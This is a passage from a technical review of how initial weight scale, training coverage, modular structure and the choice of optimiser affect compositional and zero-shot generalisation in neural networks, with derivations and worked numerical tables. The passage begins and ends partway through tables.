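| Symbolic addition | right rule, outputs too small | exact between the trained values, too small beyond them |
| Context rule, CD-1 and CD-2 | succeeds for most random networks | succeeds |
| Context rule, CD-3 | depends on the random network | fails through the context shortcut |
| Transitive equivalence | fails | succeeds |
| Transitive ordering | succeeds | generalises poorly |

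The entry for rich networks on symbolic addition comes from training groups such as −4 and 4. Deep ReLU networks trained on these groups gave exact totals for the values in between, where the formula for a fixed representation predicts a leak.

Lippl and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied transitive ordering in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in Transitive Inference*. They found that minimising the output weights on a fixed representation was enough to produce a consistent ranking, as long as the representation kept some trace of the separate items. Rich networks instead minimised their hidden weights, which gave them a local code that did not extend the ranking to untrained pairs. Learning new features therefore harmed generalisation on a task that the fixed features already suited.

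Cheng and Lippl made the ordering task harder by adding an exception to the training data for a ranking of nine items, the false comparison that item 6 beats item 4. A kernel model could memorise the exception and still order most of the other items, but some models then placed item 7 above item 3, although the exception involved neither item. A stronger penalty on the size of the output weights made this error more likely. Strong weight decay, by contrast, helped the transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained.

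Cheng and Lippl found the same mistakes in pretrained language models with one to four billion weights, which they fine-tuned on comparisons between sports teams and between poker hands. The models usually ordered items correctly at either end of the ranking but were unreliable on comparisons that spanned the exception. When only the output layer was trained, strengthening the penalty for moving its weights away from their starting values eventually made the models consistently order items 3 and 7 incorrectly.

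Lazy networks can sometimes judge sameness too, if the inputs contain a clue to it. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained two-layer networks to detect whether two random vectors were identical, then tested them on vectors that had not appeared in training. They controlled the regime by scaling the networks' output, not the initial weights. Their theory predicts that rich networks reach nearly perfect accuracy after training on only five different vectors, whatever the vectors' length. Lazy networks could also learn the task, because two identical vectors add up differently from two unrelated ones, but the number of training vectors they needed grew, at worst, with the square of the vectors' length. In transitive equivalence, by contrast, nothing in the inputs distinguishes items in the same group from items in different groups.

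Richer networks did not always do better in these experiments either. When the task was to judge whether two CIFAR-100 photographs showed the same kind of object, the richest network did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted the limited number of images.

Some tasks therefore can't show whether a network has learned a new representation. *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization* (Lippl, 2025) recommends using non-additive tasks to test this, because a network with a fixed representation can solve many additive ones.

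### Why the routing network still fails from large weights

The routing result seems to contradict the kernel theory. Turning digits into Spanish combines a familiar notation with a familiar language, but the networks that Saxe and colleagues trained from large initial weights failed on such routes. The kernel theory and the routing experiment differ in what the network receives as its parts.

In the example with notations and languages, the answer depends on the number and the language, but the routing network has no input unit for the number seven. Each notation has its own random first matrix, so the hidden layer's code for 7 is no more similar to its code for VII than to its code for VIII. The fixed representation therefore has no code for the number that is shared across notations.

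The calculation behind the memorisation leak shows how much this matters, although neither group applied it to this case. Consider only the Spanish outputs, which learn from K notations and must then handle a new one. In a wide lazy network, the other languages have almost no effect on them. Let s be the salience of the number in the fixed code and r the salience of a particular number in a particular notation. For output features that average zero over the numbers, the network produces the fraction

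Ks / (Ks + r)

of the correct output. English words and Roman numerals are the two notations trained with Spanish, so K is 2. If the notations shared units for the numbers, with s = 0.4 and r = 0.2, the network would produce 80% of the correct output for digits, even though its representation never changed. In the routing network s is zero, and so is the output that it can transfer.

The routing task is therefore like transitive equivalence and the case of two cues that mean the same thing. To generalise in all three, a network must treat inputs as equivalent even though they look unrelated. Lazy training can't create that equivalence, but with small initial weights the routing network creates it by learning one code for all the notations.

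A network's architecture can hide similarities in the data. In the routing experiment with rotated handwritten digits, neighbouring domains contained nearly identical pictures, but separate encoders with large random weights gave those pictures unrelated codes. With a single encoder for all domains, neighbouring rotations would start with similar codes, and the kernel theory suggests that a lazy network would generalise at least partly between them. Training the routing network from large weights with a shared encoder would test this explanation.

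This explanation does not apply directly to the transformers that failed on new pairs of arithmetic operations. The kernel theory assumes that each part already has a fixed place in the input. Although the transformers' task resembles symbolic addition, they first had to find the relevant number among seven, and its position varied between inputs.

A fixed representation with shared parts can also come from earlier training. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a frozen image code must look like for a linear readout trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. They required the readout to give the same predictions whichever suitable set of combinations it was trained on. For concepts with two possible values, they proved that the code of an image must then be a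 sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must move the code in perpendicular directions.

They found this structure to some extent in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and in DINO, which learns from pictures alone. Models whose representations were closer to this structure also tended to do better on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across pretrained models, but it is consistent with the kernel theory that a network can combine parts without changing its representation if earlier training has already separated them.

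## The case that small weights are not enough: useful and useless structure learned together

Small initial weights help the routing network because its shared pathway is separate from its private pathways and can learn faster than they do. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies data without this separation, combining features that carry over to new items with features that belong to one item only. It shows that an ordinary deep linear network learns the two together, even from small initial weights. The paper concludes that depth, small random weights and gradient descent do not by themselves produce a fully systematic mapping.

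### Reusable and item-specific features

In the motivating example, an agent must reach an object in a maze. The network receives the object's position and a description of the object, which may be large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. It must output a series of left and right turns, plus a signal for one memorised behaviour unique to that object.

Size, shape and colour are reusable features because several objects share each of them. Each takes the value 1 or −1. Position is item-specific because every object has its own input unit, which is zero for all other objects. The outputs divide in the same way. Each turn copies one reusable feature, and each object has its own output unit for its memorised behaviour.

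Five numbers define a dataset. It has n_x reusable inputs and n_y reusable outputs. Every combination of the reusable inputs occurs once, so there are N = 2^(n_x) items. The dataset also has k_x copies of the item-specific input units and k_y copies of the item-specific output units, all of which have the value r when on.

Suppose n_x = 3, n_y = 1, k_x = 3, k_y = 1 and r = 1. There are then eight objects, 27 input units (three reusable and 24 item-specific) and nine output units (one reusable and eight item-specific). Suppose also that the reusable output is a turn, left for red objects and right for blue ones. The network can produce the correct turn from the colour unit, the item-specific units or any mixture of the two, with zero training error in every case.

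### Systematic generalisation as low rank

Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding and learning a part of the dataset whose rank is lower than the rank of the whole. The rank is the number of different items that a linear network must see before it knows the full mapping. The whole dataset in the example has rank 8 because every object has units of its own, so the network must see all eight objects. The reusable part has rank 3.

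Three objects are therefore enough for the reusable part, as long as no two are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. The chance that three randomly chosen objects include no opposites is 6/7 × 4/6, or 57%. Four randomly chosen objects are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough.

To see whether networks find the low-rank part by themselves, the researchers trained linear networks on three of the eight objects and tested them on the other five. The networks had 50 hidden units, and their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001.

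| Inputs | Outputs | Result on the five new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable | Reusable | succeeds |
| Item-specific | Item-specific | fails |
| Both | Both | fails, even on the reusable outputs |
| Both | Item-specific | fails |
| Both | Reusable | fails |

In the last row, a perfect solution exists that uses only the reusable inputs. The network learned this solution from the same three objects in the first row, but adding the item-specific inputs was enough to prevent the network from learning it.

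### The learning curve of each channel

In a deep linear network with one hidden layer, each channel follows its own S-shaped curve. Let λ be the strength of a channel in the correlation between inputs and outputs, δ the variance of the inputs along its input direction, and π₀ its strength in the untrained network. At time t its strength is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)].

The strength ends at λ/δ. Every dataset of this kind has at most three different values of λ:

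λ₁ = √((k_x r² + N)(k_y r² + N)) / N

λ₂ = √((k_x r² + N) k_y r²) / N

λ₃ = √(k_x k_y) r² / N.

The input variance δ is (k_x r² + N)/N for the first two and k_x r²/N for the third. The table gives the values for the example, and its times assume π₀ = 0.0001.

| What the channel carries | Number of channels | λ | Final strength, λ/δ | Half learned at (units of τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 3.7 |
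| Size and shape | 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 9.7 |
| Remaining differences between objects | 5 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 20.0 |

The network learns the colour channel first, because colour also predicts the turn. At time 6, that channel is complete and the others have hardly started.

### What the strongest channel mixes

The colour channel's input direction includes the colour unit and all 24 item-specific units, because those units also predict the turn. The item-specific weights are positive for the red objects and negative for the blue ones. The channel's output direction includes the turn and all eight memorised behaviours.

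The researchers' formulas for the channel's directions give a final weight of 8/11 from the colour unit to the turn, and a weight of size 1/11 from each item-specific unit. Each object switches on three item-specific units, so 73% of the correct turn comes from its colour and 27% from those three units. The colour unit gets more weight because it is active for all eight objects, while each item-specific unit is active for only one.

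A ninth object with a familiar description, but with item-specific units that training never used, would get only 73% of the correct turn. Lippl and Stachenfeld found this memorisation leak in fixed representations, but here it occurs in a network that starts from small weights and learns its features. Stopping early does not help, because the contributions of the description and the item-specific units belong to one channel and grow in the same proportion throughout training.

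The outputs mix as well. Once the network has learned the colour channel, a red object produces an output of 0.125 for the memorised behaviour of every red object and −0.125 for that of every blue object. The correct outputs are 1 for the object's own behaviour and 0 for the others. The network can't learn the turn without also learning these incorrect outputs, which the weaker channels later correct.

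Jarvis and colleagues prove that this happens for every dataset of this kind with both sorts of feature in its inputs and outputs. As soon as a fully connected network has learned anything about how the reusable inputs predict the reusable outputs, item-specific inputs also affect the reusable outputs, and reusable inputs affect the item-specific outputs. In simulations, four learning rules other than gradient descent changed the speed of learning but not the final mapping.

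The proof shows that the leak is never zero, but it can be small. When training covers every item, the reusable input contributes N/(N + k_x r²) of the turn. With ten reusable features instead of three, this is 1024/1027, or 99.7%. The leak matters most when items are few or item-specific features are strong.

The result also depends on how the weights connect. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) shows that in deep linear networks with one output, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The mixture of colour and item-specific units has a sum of 0.73, and the solution that uses colour alone has a sum of 1, so the network learns the mixture. The network made of ab − cd units, where each input has its own four weights, instead ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values when it starts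 from very small weights. The colour-only solution has a sum of 1, and any use of the item-specific units makes the sum larger, so this network would learn the systematic solution from the same data.

### Modules that split the structure exactly

A modular network sends different parts of the input or output through separate hidden layers. Jarvis and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the network.

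Suppose separate modules produce the reusable and the item-specific outputs, but both read all the inputs. The turn and the memorised behaviours then no longer share a channel, but the turn still depends on the item-specific inputs. In the example, the final weights are the same as before, 8/11 and 1/11, so the split changes the course of learning without removing this dependence.

If one module connects only reusable inputs to reusable outputs, and another connects only item-specific inputs to item-specific outputs, the first module's problem has rank 3 and the module generalises. The split must be exact. When the researchers assigned even one block of item-specific outputs to the module for reusable outputs, that module behaved like the fully connected network. They give the example of a module meant to recognise the colour red, which will also learn the Ferrari logo if many of the red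 objects in training carry it.

Someone therefore has to know or find the right split, and training does not reliably find it. According to *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026), learned modules often fail to match a task's structure even when that structure is explicitly modular, and free communication between modules can weaken their specialisation. Built-in modules work better. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with built-in modules learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs and extended it far beyond the training data, because each module had learned a function of one input.

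ReLU networks do not form exact modules either. In the three-context task that Jarvis and colleagues studied, each pathway open in two contexts also produced outputs that belonged to the third. The other pathways learned to cancel these errors, so the answers depended on a balance between all of them. A second hidden layer let the network choose its switches more flexibly, but its pathways still served two contexts each.

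### Pictures of numbers from 0 to 999

To test the idea in a nonlinear network, the researchers made pictures of the numbers 0 to 999 by placing three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to produce two kinds of label. The first named each digit separately, using 30 output units, and was reusable because the same ten digits recur across the numbers. The second named the whole number, with a separate output unit for each of the 1,000 numbers.

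One experiment compared an ordinary convolutional network with a split one, which had two sets of convolutional layers, each with half the filters, one for the digit labels and one for the whole-number labels. Both networks started from small random weights and were trained with plain SGD, and the results are averages over ten runs. At first the two networks named the digits in test pictures equally well. The split network's error on digits then fell close to zero on both training and test pictures, while the ordinary network's test error stayed much higher. The ordinary network's training error on digits also could not reach its lowest level until the network had largely learned the whole-number labels.

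Neither network could name the whole numbers in the test pictures, numbers it had probably never seen in training. The split network also struggled with the training pictures, where its error on whole numbers never fell below about 40% of its starting value. Sharing layers with the digit task helped the ordinary network memorise.

The experiment supports the claim that useless labels can spoil a useful representation. But it did not vary the initial scale, so it cannot show how much smaller weights would have reduced the problem. It also fits the linear theory only loosely, because the split separated only the outputs. Under the linear equations, that should not change the final mapping to the digits, so the improvement must come from something the linear theory leaves out, perhaps competition between the two tasks for nonlinear filters.

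### Transfer between two tasks

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) had already shown, in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, that learning two tasks together from small weights can harm one of them. They trained deep linear networks on noisy data from a low-rank mapping. If a is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and strengths are measured in units of the noise, then the noise completely hides a true channel of strength s unless s is greater than a^(1/4).

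Noise also tilts the channels that do appear. With a single true channel, the lowest test error that the network can reach, by stopping before it fits the noise, is 1 − O², where

O² = [1 − a(1 + s²)/(s²(a + s²))] × [1 − (a + s²)/(s²(1 + s²))].

O measures how well the channel's directions in the data match the true ones.

Now let the network learn two tasks with the same inputs and separate outputs. Each task has one channel of strength s, and q is the overlap between their input directions, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. The combined data have two channels, with strengths

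s√(1 + q) and s√(1 − q).

The first carries what the tasks share, and the second carries the difference between them. Whether one task helps the other depends on which input features they use, not on the responses they require.

With 100 inputs, 50 outputs per task and s = 3, these formulas give the following errors.

| Training | Lowest test error on the first task |
|---|---|
| First task alone | 0.16 |
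| With a second task that uses the same input direction | 0.11 |
| With a second task that uses an unrelated direction | 0.21 |

The unrelated task does harm because its outputs add noise and no information about the first task. Between the two extremes, a larger overlap strengthens the shared channel but weakens the channel for the difference, bringing it closer to the noise level. Even if training could stop each channel at its best time, which gradient descent cannot do, joint training would help here only if q were above about 0.90.

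Weak tasks gain more from being learned with a related task. When the first task has strength s = 0.8, noise hides it completely if the network learns it alone, so the lowest error is 1. Adding a second task of strength 3 with the same input direction reduces that error to about 0.5. Lampinen and Ganguli found the same pattern in networks with leaky ReLU units.

Learning the tasks one after the other makes the overlap even more important. Tahir and colleagues trained a deep linear network on a first task from vanishingly small weights, then froze everything except the last layer and trained that on a second task. After the first task, the network's features had collapsed to a single direction, the one that the first task needed. If θ is the angle between the two tasks' directions, σ² the noise variance and n the number of examples of the second task, the error on that task is

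sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

At an angle of 30 degrees, no amount of data brings the error with frozen features below 0.25. With 500 input dimensions and σ = 0.2, a network that learns the second task from scratch has an error of 0.81 after 100 examples, so the frozen features help. After 1,000 examples its error is 0.04, so they hurt. Here the small initial weights cause the problem, because they lead the network to discard every direction that the first task did not use. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) also finds that learning from scratch can be better with enough data on the second task, since the transferred features may include noise from the first.

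### Shared structure that fades during training

The initial scale can still affect a network during training, even when the data determine its final state. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed networks that learn about objects with two properties, such as shape and colour. They measured whether changing a circle to a square moves the network's internal code in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. A score of 1 means the two directions are identical.

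Let ν be the strength of the structure specific to particular pairings of shape and colour, divided by the strength of shape itself. It has one value for the inputs, ν_x, and one for the targets, ν_y. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the final score is

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

whatever the initial weights. If both ratios are 0.5, the score ends at 0.33. If the targets contain no pairing-specific structure at all, it ends at 1.

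When shape is the stronger structure overall, small initial weights let the score rise above its final value during training, then fall back. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the peak comes to 1, and the time the network spends near the peak grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial scale. So a researcher who stops training at a fixed time could see a perfectly shared code that longer training would partly destroy. In small image networks trained on pictures of simple shapes, the peak score was also lower when the initial weights were larger.

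The analysis assumes that the last layer is always optimal for the current features. All four pairings of shape and colour also appear in training, so the score measures shared structure, not zero-shot generalisation. Pairing-specific structure has its own channel here, so small initial weights can delay it. In the maze example, the item-specific units share a channel with colour, so there is no separate channel to delay.

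### Why the routing network escapes the problem

In the routing network that Saxe and colleagues built, switches separate the routes, so the hidden matrix receives the same correlations between items and features from every route. No input unit identifies the route, so nothing route-specific can join the shared channels. Route-specific structure can grow only in the separate, slower private pathways.

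Another difference is that the routing test holds out routes, while the maze test holds out items. In the routing task, the network learns the features of individual items, such as the canary's ability to fly, along with the shared ones. This does no harm because every item appears on every trained route. In the maze task, item-specific structure is useless because it doesn't apply to the new items in the test.

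The problem should return if each trained route had its own input unit that fed the hidden matrix and stayed open. Those units would predict the features that all items share, such as growing, and gradient descent would assign part of that output to them. That part would be missing on an untrained route, as it is for the ninth object in the maze.

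## How many combinations training must cover

Saxe and colleagues got different results on untrained routes by changing the initial weights and keeping the data fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld got different results by changing which combinations a fixed representation was trained on. The two influences can be compared using a grid with a row for each input part and a column for each output part, so that every cell is a task combination. Training fills some cells, and zero-shot generalisation means filling in the others correctly.

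If each cell holds a single number, this is matrix completion, the problem of recovering a whole matrix from some of its entries. Film recommendation is a familiar case, where rows are viewers, columns are films and cells hold ratings.

### A grid with one missing cell

Suppose three of four cells are known.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | ? |

A factorised model fills the grid with the product of two weight matrices, so it is a linear network with one hidden layer. Each row and each column has a code, and the number in a cell is the dot product of its row's code and its column's code. The model can reach zero training error with any value in the missing cell.

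| Value in the missing cell | What is special about it | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the cell keeps an initial output of zero | 2.56 and 1.56 | 4.12 |
| 1 | smallest nuclear norm | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 4 | lowest rank | 5 and 0 | 5 |

When the missing value x is at most 4, the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) is √((x − 1)² + 16), which is smallest at x = 1. The grid has rank one only if x = 4, because only then is each cell the product of one number for its row (1 or 2) and one for its column (1 or 2).

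In a wide model with large random weights, the missing cell stays near its initial value. Training on the known cell to its left moves row 2's code in the direction of column 1's code, which is nearly perpendicular to column 2's. Training on the known cell above it doesn't help for the same reason. The routing network fails on untrained routes in this way.

When the initial weights are tiny, the model's prediction for the missing cell approaches 4. Early in training, the model learns as if that cell were 0, and the grid with 0 filled in has channels of strength 2.56 and 1.56. The stronger channel grows much larger than the weaker one, as in any deep linear network with small initial weights, and one channel is enough to fit all three known cells. Once the stronger channel fits them, no error is left for the weaker one to learn from.

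### Lowest rank or smallest nuclear norm

Researchers first conjectured that gradient descent from weights near zero would find the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which in this grid is 1. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many known entries, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm was the true matrix, and the factorised models found it. With few known entries, the models found fits with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the smallest-norm fit, and these were closer to the true matrix.

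Depth strengthens this preference. Arora and colleagues showed that in a product of N matrices, a channel of strength s grows at a rate proportional to s^(2 − 2/N). For the same gradient, a channel of strength 0.01 grows 100 times as slowly as one of strength 1 with two matrices, and about 460 times as slowly with three, as in the routing network. Smaller initial weights pushed the two-matrix models further towards low rank but made no visible difference to the deeper models, whose initial weights already had a standard deviation of 0.001.

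A preference for low rank can also lead to absurd answers. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) proves that on some natural completion problems, with probability at least 0.5, every norm of the solution grows towards infinity while the rank essentially falls to its minimum. For example, low rank and small norm conflict in a two-by-two grid with one missing cell, where the cells next to it hold 1 and the opposite cell holds 0. No finite value gives the grid rank one, but larger values bring it closer to rank one.

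Weight decay can help a model that starts with large weights to generalise, though the model may reach a different solution than it would from small weights. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied a factorised model that starts with large weights and an output of zero. They proved that it first fits the known cells and fills the others with 0. If α is the initial scale and λ the weight decay, the solution changes sharply at about time ln(α)/λ, when weight decay has shrunk the initial weights to an ordinary size. The model then moves towards the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which for a product of two matrices is the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

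They tested this on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one, using 5% of its cells for training. The model fitted these cells in about ten steps, but its error on the other cells fell only after about a million. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reports the same sequence with half the cells used for training. All but three of the singular values slowly decayed, and the model recovered the true low-rank matrix.

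With only three known cells in the two-by-two grid, weight decay leads to a prediction of about 1 for the fourth cell, not 4. The penalised loss is lowest near 1 whatever the initial weights, so a small decay applied for long enough should eventually move even a model with small initial weights away from 4. Weight decay can therefore replace small initial weights only when training covers enough cells that the lowest-rank fit also has the smallest nuclear norm.

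### Whether the trained cells are connected

The positions of the known cells matter as well as their number. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call two known cells linked if they share a row or a column. A set of known cells is connected if a chain of links joins every pair. The three cells in the two-by-two grid are connected, because the cell holding 1 is linked to both of the others.

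The researchers trained factorised models from small random weights on many patterns of known cells. When the cells were connected, the models consistently found the lowest-rank fit. When the cells were disconnected, the models generally found neither the lowest-rank fit nor the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The exception was a pattern in which every connected group was a completely known block, where the models found the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

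In one example, the known cells of a 3 × 3 grid were a block of four in the top left corner and a single cell in the bottom right. The model did not find a fit of the lowest possible rank, which is 2. It did when the researchers added a known cell in the bottom left, which connected the two groups. Bai and colleagues have experimental evidence that connection is enough, but they did not prove it.

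Connected training combinations do not ensure that a model with large initial weights will generalise. In a 4 × 4 grid with only one missing cell, the lowest possible rank was 3, and only one value of the missing cell achieved it. Models with large initial weights almost always ended at rank 4. As the initial scale fell, the fourth singular value shrank towards zero.

The same idea applies to the routing task, although each of its cells holds a whole mapping and its network has a third matrix that all the cells share. In the example with three notations and three languages, the six trained tasks are connected. If training instead covered translating digits and English words into French and German, and Roman numerals into Spanish only, the Roman task would share neither a notation nor a language with any other trained task.

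No initial scale could solve this problem, because of a symmetry in the network. Reversing the sign of every weight in both the matrix that reads Roman numerals and the matrix that writes Spanish leaves the output of every trained task unchanged, since the two reversals cancel when the network turns Roman numerals into Spanish. But the output for turning digits into Spanish changes sign. Random initial weights are equally likely to lead to either network, and both fit the training data equally well.

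Connecting a grid of M inputs and M outputs takes at least 2M − 1 trained cells, which is five of the nine cells in the language example.

### The 40% figure

Saxe and colleagues needed many more routes than that. Their networks became reliable on untrained routes only at about 40% coverage, both in the simulation with ten domains and on much larger grids of image tasks. In the experiment comparing SGD with another optimiser, Dragutinović and colleagues succeeded with SGD after training on only two of seven outputs per input.

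| Experiment | Domains (M) | Outputs per input (K) | Trained routes | Fewest that could connect the grid | Speed of shared pathway relative to private (K√M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues, simulation | 10 | 4 | 40 of 100 | 19 | 13 |
| Saxe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 16 | 640 of 1,600 | 79 | 101 |
| Saxe and colleagues, MNIST | 100 | 40 | 4,000 of 10,000 | 199 | 400 |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 14 of 49 | 13 | 5 |

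Saxe and colleagues attribute the figure to the strength of the race, since the shared pathway's lead grows with the number of outputs per input.

This explains why more coverage helps, but not why the threshold is 40%. The speed advantage in the last column varies from 13 to 400 among experiments with the same threshold, and the experiment that needed the lowest coverage had the smallest advantage. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. By the earlier calculation for ten domains, a private pathway would grow by only 19% at K = 2 and 9% at K = 4 before the shared one finished, which would leave little error on untrained routes. Partly shared arrangements may compete more strongly with the shared pathway, because they are faster than private pathways and still fail on some routes.

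Several differences in setup could explain why the seven-domain network managed with less:

- Two outputs are 29% of seven but only 20% of ten, so the coverage was closer to 40% than the number of outputs suggests.
- Dragutinović and colleagues tested one level of coverage and found that it worked, whereas the 40% figure marks the point at which success became reliable as coverage rose.
- They trained input j with outputs j and j + 1, and the last input with the last output and the first. This ring connects all the domains and trains every output twice. If each of ten inputs instead trained with two outputs chosen at random, on average about one output would never be trained at all.
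- The four items and their noiseless targets are much simpler than images, although Saxe and colleagues used similar items in their simulation.

The ring has one route more than the minimum. It stays connected if any one route is removed, but splits into separate groups if two are removed. Its success and the lower figure of 25% that Saxe and colleagues found with leaky ReLU units both suggest that the 40% figure is specific to particular experiments. Neither research group varied the initial scale and the coverage together in a full grid, which would show how far smaller weights can lower the threshold.

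### Pictures with unseen combinations

Ordinary image networks can need far more coverage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as an object's colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k training combinations.

Each property had three values, and each value appeared in two training combinations, so training covered six of the nine possible combinations. A ResNet-50 was nearly perfect on these six, but the researchers report that its accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on the other three. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17%. The researchers used test results to choose the best version of each network, so a normal training procedure would probably do worse.

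More pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. With three values and only one combination per value, training sets of 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 pictures all left a gap of 60 to 80%. Each colour then occurs with only one shape, so a network can infer the shape from the colour and be right on every training picture, however many there are.

Accuracy on new combinations rose as training covered more of the possible combinations. When training covered less than about 10% of them, the networks relied on misleading features and did no better than chance on new combinations. Between 25 and 75%, a simple classifier trained on all combinations could read both properties from the network's features, but the network's own accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above 75%, the network's representation of a picture was close to the sum of two vectors, one for each property,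 and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

Uselis and colleagues proved that training on two combinations per value is enough for a linear classifier to identify both properties in every unseen combination, if the features have this additive form and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80. The 20 should also not split into groups that share no colours or shapes. If five colours occurred only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, many classifiers would fit the training pictures but give different answers for the remaining pairs.

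Two combinations per value are provably enough to use an additive representation, but in the experiments a network trained from scratch needed many more to form one. Pretrained networks fell in between. When the researchers fitted the vectors from two combinations per value, the best of these networks exceeded 90% on some properties but was unreliable on others. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. The study did not vary the initial scale, so it does not show whether smaller initial weights would have produced the additive form from fewer combinations.

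### How far scale and coverage can replace each other

Modular addition gives the clearest theoretical evidence that the training regime affects how much coverage a network needs. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, so there are p² combinations. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a lazily trained network cannot generalise well unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of these combinations, however large p is. A network that fits the data while keeping its largest weight small needs a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3), so when p is eight times larger, about half the fraction is enough.

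In these experiments, the networks fitted the training data in the lazy regime and began to generalise only after leaving it. Reducing the initial scale shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and eventually removed it. Small initial weights can therefore let a network generalise from a sparse but informative set of training combinations, as in the ring of 14 routes.

The scale of the initial weights cannot supply information missing from the training data, and neither can weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes models that start with large weights and train on far fewer samples than exact recovery requires. With weight decay, their test error changed abruptly late in training, much as in grokking, but they did not reach the right answer. A sudden improvement after long training therefore does not prove that a network has learned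 the rule.

Training on more combinations cannot always make up for large initial weights. If the routing network started from large weights and trained on 48 of its 49 routes, the last route would still share no useful code with the others, and training would change its output only by noise. More combinations help at any initial scale when the fixed representation already contains the parts, as in symbolic addition, where they shrink the memorisation leak.

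## Whether the optimiser matters as much as the starting scale

The race between pathways depends on gradient descent growing channels with strong support in the data faster than channels with weak support. Small initial weights let the faster channels get far ahead. Some widely used optimisers, including Muon, do not favour strongly supported channels in this way. A simplified version of Muon is the training rule that failed on the routing network's untrained routes, where SGD succeeded.

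### Saddle points and one-at-a-time learning

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns its channels one at a time, strongest first. A channel of strength s takes a time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn. After the network learns one channel, the loss hardly changes until it starts to learn the next, because the network is close to a saddle point. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions.

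The simplest saddle point has all the weights at zero. Changing one matrix there has no effect on the output, because the other matrices are still zero. Later saddle points are similar. Suppose a network with two matrices, U followed by V, has learned its strongest channels perfectly and has no weight in the others. The gradient for U is the transpose of V times the remaining error. That error lies entirely in the unlearned channels, where V is zero, so the gradient is zero.

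A real network never reaches such a point exactly, because the next channel still has a small weight. The loss stays on a plateau until that weight grows rapidly. The rank of the network's mapping therefore rises in steps, and smaller initial weights make the plateaus longer.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this explanation to convolutional and attention-based networks, where a simple solution needs few convolutional kernels or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) examines how gradient descent leaves the first saddle point in deep ReLU networks. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times the second largest, so it is at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer.

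### Muon gives every channel the same step

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, removes the differences in speed. It keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix, splits that average into its channels, and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the update has the same size in every direction. Computing the split exactly at each step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version used for theory, computes the split exactly and keeps no running average.

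For a network with two matrices that starts from almost zero, Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral gradient descent gives a channel the strength

σ(t) = min(t², s).

Under Muon, all channels follow the same curve until each reaches its target, so a channel of strength s finishes in a time proportional to √s, with the weakest finishing first. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, describe growth as multiplicative under gradient descent and additive under Muon. Gradient descent increases a singular value in proportion to its current size, while Muon adds a fixed amount per step.

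The earlier example, in which two channels of strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.0001, shows the contrast. The table also includes spectral gradient descent with very noisy gradients, a case discussed below. Time has different units in each row, so times can be compared only within a row.

| Training rule | Strong channel half learned | Weak channel half learned | Weak channel's strength when the strong one is half learned |
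|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.001 |
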